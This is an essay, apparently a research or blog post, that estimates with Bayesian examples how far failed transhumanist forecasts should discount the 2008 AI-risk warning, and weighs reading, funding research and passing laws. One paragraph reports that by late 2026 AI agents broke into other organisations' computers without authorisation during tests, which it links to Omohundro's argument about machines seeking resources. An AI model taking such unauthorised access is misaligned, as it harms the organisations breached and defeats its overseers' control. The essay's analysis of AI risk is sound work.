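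Other commenters objected that most people cannot follow the mathematics of quantum physics. One thought these people should rely on polls of experts and would be irrational to treat many-worlds as certain. The reply was that an anchor must be true but need not be easy, and that respondents may reach it by doing the mathematics or by trusting the right physicists. This answers the objection about difficulty only for readers who already accept many-worlds.

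Another commenter warned that publishing the anchor beliefs would encourage people to adopt them to look rational. The obvious reply was not to test LessWrong readers on those beliefs, but the problem is wider. Yudkowsky had written at length in favour of many-worlds, atheism and cryonics, so his readers might hold all three views because they had read the same blog. A survey would find that the beliefs clustered even if none of them was true. A view that is unpopular in general can also be common in a smaller group, as libertarian views are in Hanson's economics department, and holding it there takes no independence.

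Hanson had asked whether outsiders could recognise correct contrarians by the kind of excuse they give for disagreeing with experts, without examining the details. Yudkowsky was mostly pessimistic about this. He was impressed when contrarians could show that a profession had ignored its own experimental results for decades, but he said he had no such argument about AI. He also imagined Hanson objecting that contrarians might care more about signalling to fellow nonconformists than about the truth. Yudkowsky answered that some unpopular views matter a great deal if they are correct. That is a reason to investigate them, but it doesn't help identify the correct ones.

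He preferred to examine arguments directly, and wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat". If that is right, neither critics nor transhumanists should rely mainly on the reputation of the people who hold a view.

### The AI warning in late 2026

The AI risk claim has gained much more respectable support since 2008. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks with Yann LeCun, who rejects such fears. Experts remain divided, but critics can no longer say that leading scientists have ignored the subject.

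There is also some direct evidence. By late 2026 AI companies had reported that their own agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation during tests. This fits Omohundro's argument that a machine will seek access and resources as a means to another goal, although mistakes in setting up the tests contributed in some cases. The companies found out and stopped the agents, which may be much harder with a more capable machine.

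The largest claims remain untested. Nobody has built a machine that far exceeds people at everything or seen the runaway improvement that Good described, and no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale Yudkowsky feared. The old Extropians still disagree. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate in which Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the existential risk of not building it.

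The 2008 observer could not have used any of this. It would also be circular to count the AI warning among the community's successes to show that people should have trusted it. Doubting a claim can be reasonable on the evidence available even if the claim turns out to be true.

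## How large a discount was justified?

In the example below, an observer starts by giving the AI warning a 5% probability of being true, and raises that to 8.7% on hearing it from a community of unknown reliability. Three failed forecasts from that community lower the probability to 7.0% if the failures share a cause and 5.5% if they don't, and no number of failures can lower it below 5%. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them, but varying them shows which ones matter.

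### Three failed forecasts

The observer gives the AI risk claim a probability of 5% before learning who believes it. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the same number as the median estimate, among participants at an Oxford conference that July, of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100.

But that survey can't supply the prior. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take its results with a grain of salt. The participants had probably already heard the AI warning, so an observer who started from their estimate and then updated on the warning would count the community's testimony twice. The participants also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction from molecular nanotechnology weapons, and anyone who thought that too high had some reason to distrust their estimate for AI.

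Suppose the observer thinks the community has a 50% chance of being reliable, so *r* is 0.5. A reliable community would assert the AI risk claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, while an unreliable one would assert it with probability 0.5 either way. The earlier formula then becomes

likelihood ratio = 0.5 / [0.05*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)] = 1 / (1 − 0.9*r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the ratio is about 1.82, which raises the probability from 5% to 8.7%.

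As before, each failed forecast halves the odds that the community is reliable. Three independent failures reduce those odds from 1:1 to 1:8, and *r* falls to one ninth. But if a single mistake caused all three, they count as one failure and *r* falls only to one third. Drexler's dates for reviving patients and settling space, for example, both depended on his date for assemblers.

| What the observer knows of the community | *r* | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the AI risk claim |
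|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly reliable | 1 | 10 | 34% |
| Nothing about its record | 0.5 | 1.82 | 8.7% |
| Three failures with one cause | 0.33 | 1.43 | 7.0% |
| Three independent failures | 0.11 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| Certainly unreliable | 0 | 1 | 5.0% |

The discount can be at most 3.7 percentage points, because that is how much the community's warning had raised the probability. A sceptic who had not raised the probability on hearing the warning had nothing to discount.

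An observer can easily count the strangeness of the AI claim twice. In this example, a reliable community would rarely assert something with only a 5% chance of being true, so hearing the assertion should reduce the observer's trust from 50% to about 13%. The 8.7% figure already includes that loss of trust. An observer who put the 13% back into the formula would count the loss again and get 5.6%, which is too low.

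### Changing the inputs

| Change to the example | Probability before any failures | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| The prior is 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| The prior is 20% | 31% | 22% |
| The observer starts 80% sure that the community is reliable | 16% | 7.0% |
| The observer starts 20% sure | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| The forecasts were so hard that reliable communities miss 80% and unreliable ones 90% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
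| There is only a 50% chance that reliability elsewhere carries over to AI | 8.7% | 6.8% |

The prior affects the final probability far more than the community's forecasting record does. Raising the prior from 1% to 20% makes the final probability about 20 times as large, whereas three failed forecasts never reduce it to less than two fifths of what it was. The reduction is largest for people who trusted the community most. Two observers who agreed about every failed forecast could still disagree enormously about AI if only one of them found it plausible that machines might far exceed people.

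The probability can fall below the prior only if the observer suspects that the community is anti-reliable, meaning more likely to assert the AI claim if it is false than if it is true. Suppose the observer gives a 50% chance that the community is reliable, 40% that its assertions are unrelated to the truth, and 10% that it is anti-reliable. Suppose also that an anti-reliable community would assert the AI claim with probability 5% if it is true and 50% if it is false, and that the three kinds of community would miss 30%, 60% and 90% of their forecasts, respectively. The probability of the AI claim is then 8.0% before any failed forecasts, 5.7% after one and 3.4% after three independent ones.

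An observer with good reason for that suspicion could therefore justify a figure somewhat below 5%. Even if the observer were certain that the community was anti-reliable, the claim would still have a probability of about 0.5%.

### Readers who checked the argument

Now suppose the observer reads and fully understands the argument, and judges it five times as likely to look this good if the AI risk claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises from 5% to 21%, whether the author has a perfect record or has been wrong about everything else, because the record adds no evidence once the observer has evaluated the argument itself. If the observer instead finds the argument worthless, the probability stays at 5%, and a strong objection with a likelihood ratio of one fifth would lower it to 1%. Reading the argument can therefore lower the probability much further than learning of the claim's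 association with failed forecasts can.

Finding an argument worthless doesn't refute its conclusion. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson remembers hearing Kurzweil claim that enough computing power would somehow make AI work, and thinking it was "the stupidest thesis I've ever heard". He objected that Kurzweil had given no good reason to believe it and that important ideas might be missing. That objection was reasonable, but it only justified returning to the probability he would have given the claim before hearing Kurzweil's argument. By the 2022 lecture, Aaronson thought Kurzweil had been far closer to the truth than most people expected.

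Most readers in 2008 could check only part of the case for AI risk. A paper published that October, *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), gives a formula for using an argument that may contain a hidden flaw:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In the paper's notation, X is a catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. Flaws are common enough to matter. The paper cites an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of flawed papers would be higher still if it included serious errors that never lead to a retraction.

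The formula also applies when X is the AI risk claim. The observer's probability is 21% if the argument is sound and returns to 5% if it is flawed. The author's reputation matters because careless people leave more hidden flaws. Suppose that an argument which survives a partial check is sound 90% of the time if it comes from a reliable community and 50% of the time if it comes from an unreliable one. The AI claim then has a probability of 16.1% before any failures and 13.6% after three independent failures. The failures reduce the probability by about a seventh, compared with more than a third for an observer who relied only on the community's testimony.

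Even an observer who was 90% sure that the argument contained a fatal flaw should have ended up with a probability of 6.6%, still above the prior. The same formula limits how confidently a critic could dismiss the danger. Suppose a critic was 95% sure of an argument that AI could never be dangerous, and would have given the danger a 5% chance if that argument failed. The critic should then have given the danger a 0.25% chance, or one in 400, rather than the zero chance the argument implied.

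A critic who wants a much lower figure needs several independent arguments. Physicists had recently made such arguments against fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to Ord and colleagues, a 2008 safety analysis first argued that such black holes would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

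If three independent arguments against a claim each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a thousand. A prior of 5% would then fall to one in 20,000. Association with failed transhumanist forecasts can't justify a discount anywhere near that large, however many of those forecasts there are.

### What had failed by the end of 2008

The three failures in the example are hypothetical. The real record at the end of 2008 consisted of one clear failure, several doubtful cases and at least one success. The table gives each a rough weight. A weight of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely to come from an unreliable community as from a reliable one, and a weight below 1 counts in the community's favour.

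| Evidence available in 2008 | Weight against the community |
|---|---|
| Darwin and Harris's medical forecasts of 1988 had largely failed | 2 |
| Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI by 2005, then for one to test in 2007 | 1.5 |
| Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were looking poor | 1.5 |
| The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had moved its confident dates | 1.25 |
| Drexler had said large-scale applications by 2007 would not be surprising | 1.2 |
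| Drexler had correctly forecast global hypertext | 0.57 |

The Darwin and Harris forecasts count in full because their dates had passed. The next four get less weight because they were hopes, hedged remarks or forecasts whose dates had not arrived. The weight for hypertext assumes that a reliable community gets 70% of such forecasts right and an unreliable one 40%.

The table leaves out the missed dates of Simon, Minsky and Good, which belong in the prior, and those of Smalley and Birge, who were not transhumanists.

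Multiplying the weights gives odds of about 3.9 to 1 against the community. That puts *r* at 0.21 and the probability of the AI risk claim at 6.1%, compared with 8.7% for an observer who knew nothing of the record. For someone who had partly checked the argument, the probability falls from 16.1% to 14.2%. Both discounts are probably too large, because the calculation treats people who often disagreed as a single source and gives a mistake about emergency medicine the same weight as a mistake about AI.

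The dates that passed later make little difference, because by the end of 2008 an observer had already removed most of the weight given to the community's opinion. If Drexler's 2015, Yudkowsky's 2020 and the Center's 2025 each counted as a full, independent failure, the community would look far worse, but the 6.1% would fall only to 5.1%.

### Doubting a claim and refusing to look at it

An observer who gave the AI risk claim a 6% chance thought it was probably false. Whether to spend an afternoon on it is a separate question, because the answer also depends on the cost of the afternoon and on what the observer might learn. As a simple rule, a step is worthwhile if

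probability that the claim is true > cost of the step / benefit of the step if the claim is true

Suppose that, if the claim were true, the benefit of a few hours' reading would be 100 times the effort, the benefit of a research grant 30 times the money spent, and the benefit of a law restricting AI research only twice the harm it did. These actions are then worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 1%, about 3% and 50% respectively. An observer who puts the probability at 6.1% should read and perhaps fund research, but should not support the law. The same is true at 8.7% and at 5.0%. Discrediting the community would change a decision only if its threshold fell between 5.0% and 8.7%.

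In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel accepted that it is reasonable for people who haven't spent much time on the arguments to defer to others. He added in the discussion that if he had only ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology, he might spend most of them finding out what different people believed and how much weight to give their views, because without a background in chemistry he would not get far with the science itself. But he thought it would be a bad sign if the most engaged people talked about track records more than a fifth as much as they talked about the arguments.

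His advice suits assemblers better than AI goals, because a reader can think about AI goals without specialist training. In the example, learning that the community is worthless lowers the probability from 8.7% to 5.0%, while reading the arguments could raise it to 21% or lower it to 1%. In 2008, a reader could check who these people were and read both Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper in ten hours.

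An observer can't expect the reading to raise the probability on average. Someone who starts at 6.1% and thinks they have a one in four chance of ending at 21% must think they have a three in four chance of ending near 1%. The reading is still worthwhile because it would replace a vague doubt with a better reason to believe the claim or drop it.

### What does it cost to examine a fringe claim?

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject is so discredited that anyone who looks at it with an open mind loses credibility too. His example is cold fusion, the claim, first publicised in 1989, that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the effect. Price objects that scientists ignored later positive results because the subject was disreputable, and that it stayed disreputable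 partly because they ignored those results.

Some computer scientists may have avoided AI risk because of the reputation of the people already working on it. If so, their silence reflects that reputation rather than a separate professional judgment of the argument. An observer who discounted the argument once for its association with those people and again for the lack of experts would have partly counted the same evidence twice.

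Price thinks the threshold for attention should be low when wrongly dismissing a claim would do far more harm than investigating it for nothing. For cold fusion he proposed "a generous 5%", since few people would ignore a one in 20 chance of clean energy. Google had begun paying university researchers in 2014 to retest the claim. In 2019 they reported no sign of the effect, though the work had taught them something about metals that absorb hydrogen. They still considered the research worth the risk, which is consistent with thinking cold fusion was probably not real.

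A less obvious risk is that people who investigate a fringe claim spend their time with its supporters and best evidence, and can easily slide from thinking it worth a look to thinking it true. Price himself began by arguing only that the subject deserved attention. By 2015 he suspected it would soon be mainstream, and he bet at long odds that at least one of two inventors, Andrea Rossi and Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not done so, but thought it much more likely than not that Godes's company had what it claimed.

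There are also too many fringe claims for observers to examine each one closely. Spending five hours on each of a thousand would take about two and a half working years, and Price acknowledges that far more such claims have failed than succeeded. Reputation is a sensible way to make a quick first selection. By the end of 2008, however, the AI warning had passed other quick tests. Oxford University Press had published it, a leading AI textbook had mentioned it, and Good had set out much of the argument before any Extropian did.

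### When is it worth paying for research, or passing a law?

*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* opens with an argument by Richard Yetter-Chappell that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. If that is right, no plausible discount for AI risk's association with failed transhumanist forecasts could make it unimportant.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If the claim has a 6.1% chance of being true, and a true claim would mean a one in ten chance of human extinction, the risk is 0.61%. That is about 40 million expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the figure Ord and colleagues used. A donor willing to pay $1 million to save one life should therefore make a $1 million grant if it removes at least one part in 40 million of the risk. If the claim's chance of being true is 8.7%, the grant has to remove one part in 57 million,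 and if it is 5.0%, one part in 33 million.

Nobody in 2008 could have told these fractions apart, or known that a grant would achieve any of them. Szabo's difficulty with badly supported probabilities applies here to the grant instead of the danger. The Singularity Institute had begun with a plan to build an AI itself, so a donor could not be certain that more money would make the world safer. Ord and colleagues make a related point about dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The AI warning included a mechanism for the danger, but a donor also needed one for how the research would reduce it.

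Aaronson stayed away for this kind of reason. He had known of Yudkowsky's circle since about 2006, and in an interview with Filan (2023) he said he had neither fully endorsed its view of AI nor dismissed it. He saw no reason to think that the human brain was the limit of possible intelligence. But he believed that a science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to show researchers when they are wrong, and he thought work on AI safety had neither. Without them, he said in his lecture, a field risks "cult-like dynamics" in which influential leaders decide what is important. He joined OpenAI for a year in 2022, once people had systems on which to test their ideas.

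His objection would have been a good reason in 2008 not to spend $100 million. It is a weaker reason to refuse a small grant to find out whether the problem could be turned into mathematics or experiments, because researchers can't know that a subject is intractable until somebody has tried to study it.

A law needs much stronger support because a mistaken law does much more harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions weigh the harm of different mistakes. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, since missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe should carry the heavier burden of proof. He suggests that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which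 he puts at roughly one serious accident per ten million flights.

That demanding standard suits a machine somebody is about to switch on. In 2008 nobody was about to switch on a comparable AI, and a standard of one in ten million would have obliged governments to act on almost any disaster that someone could describe. Reading about the AI warning required much less evidence than banning AI research. A 6% chance that the warning was right would not have justified a ban, even if everyone who gave the warning had been respectable.
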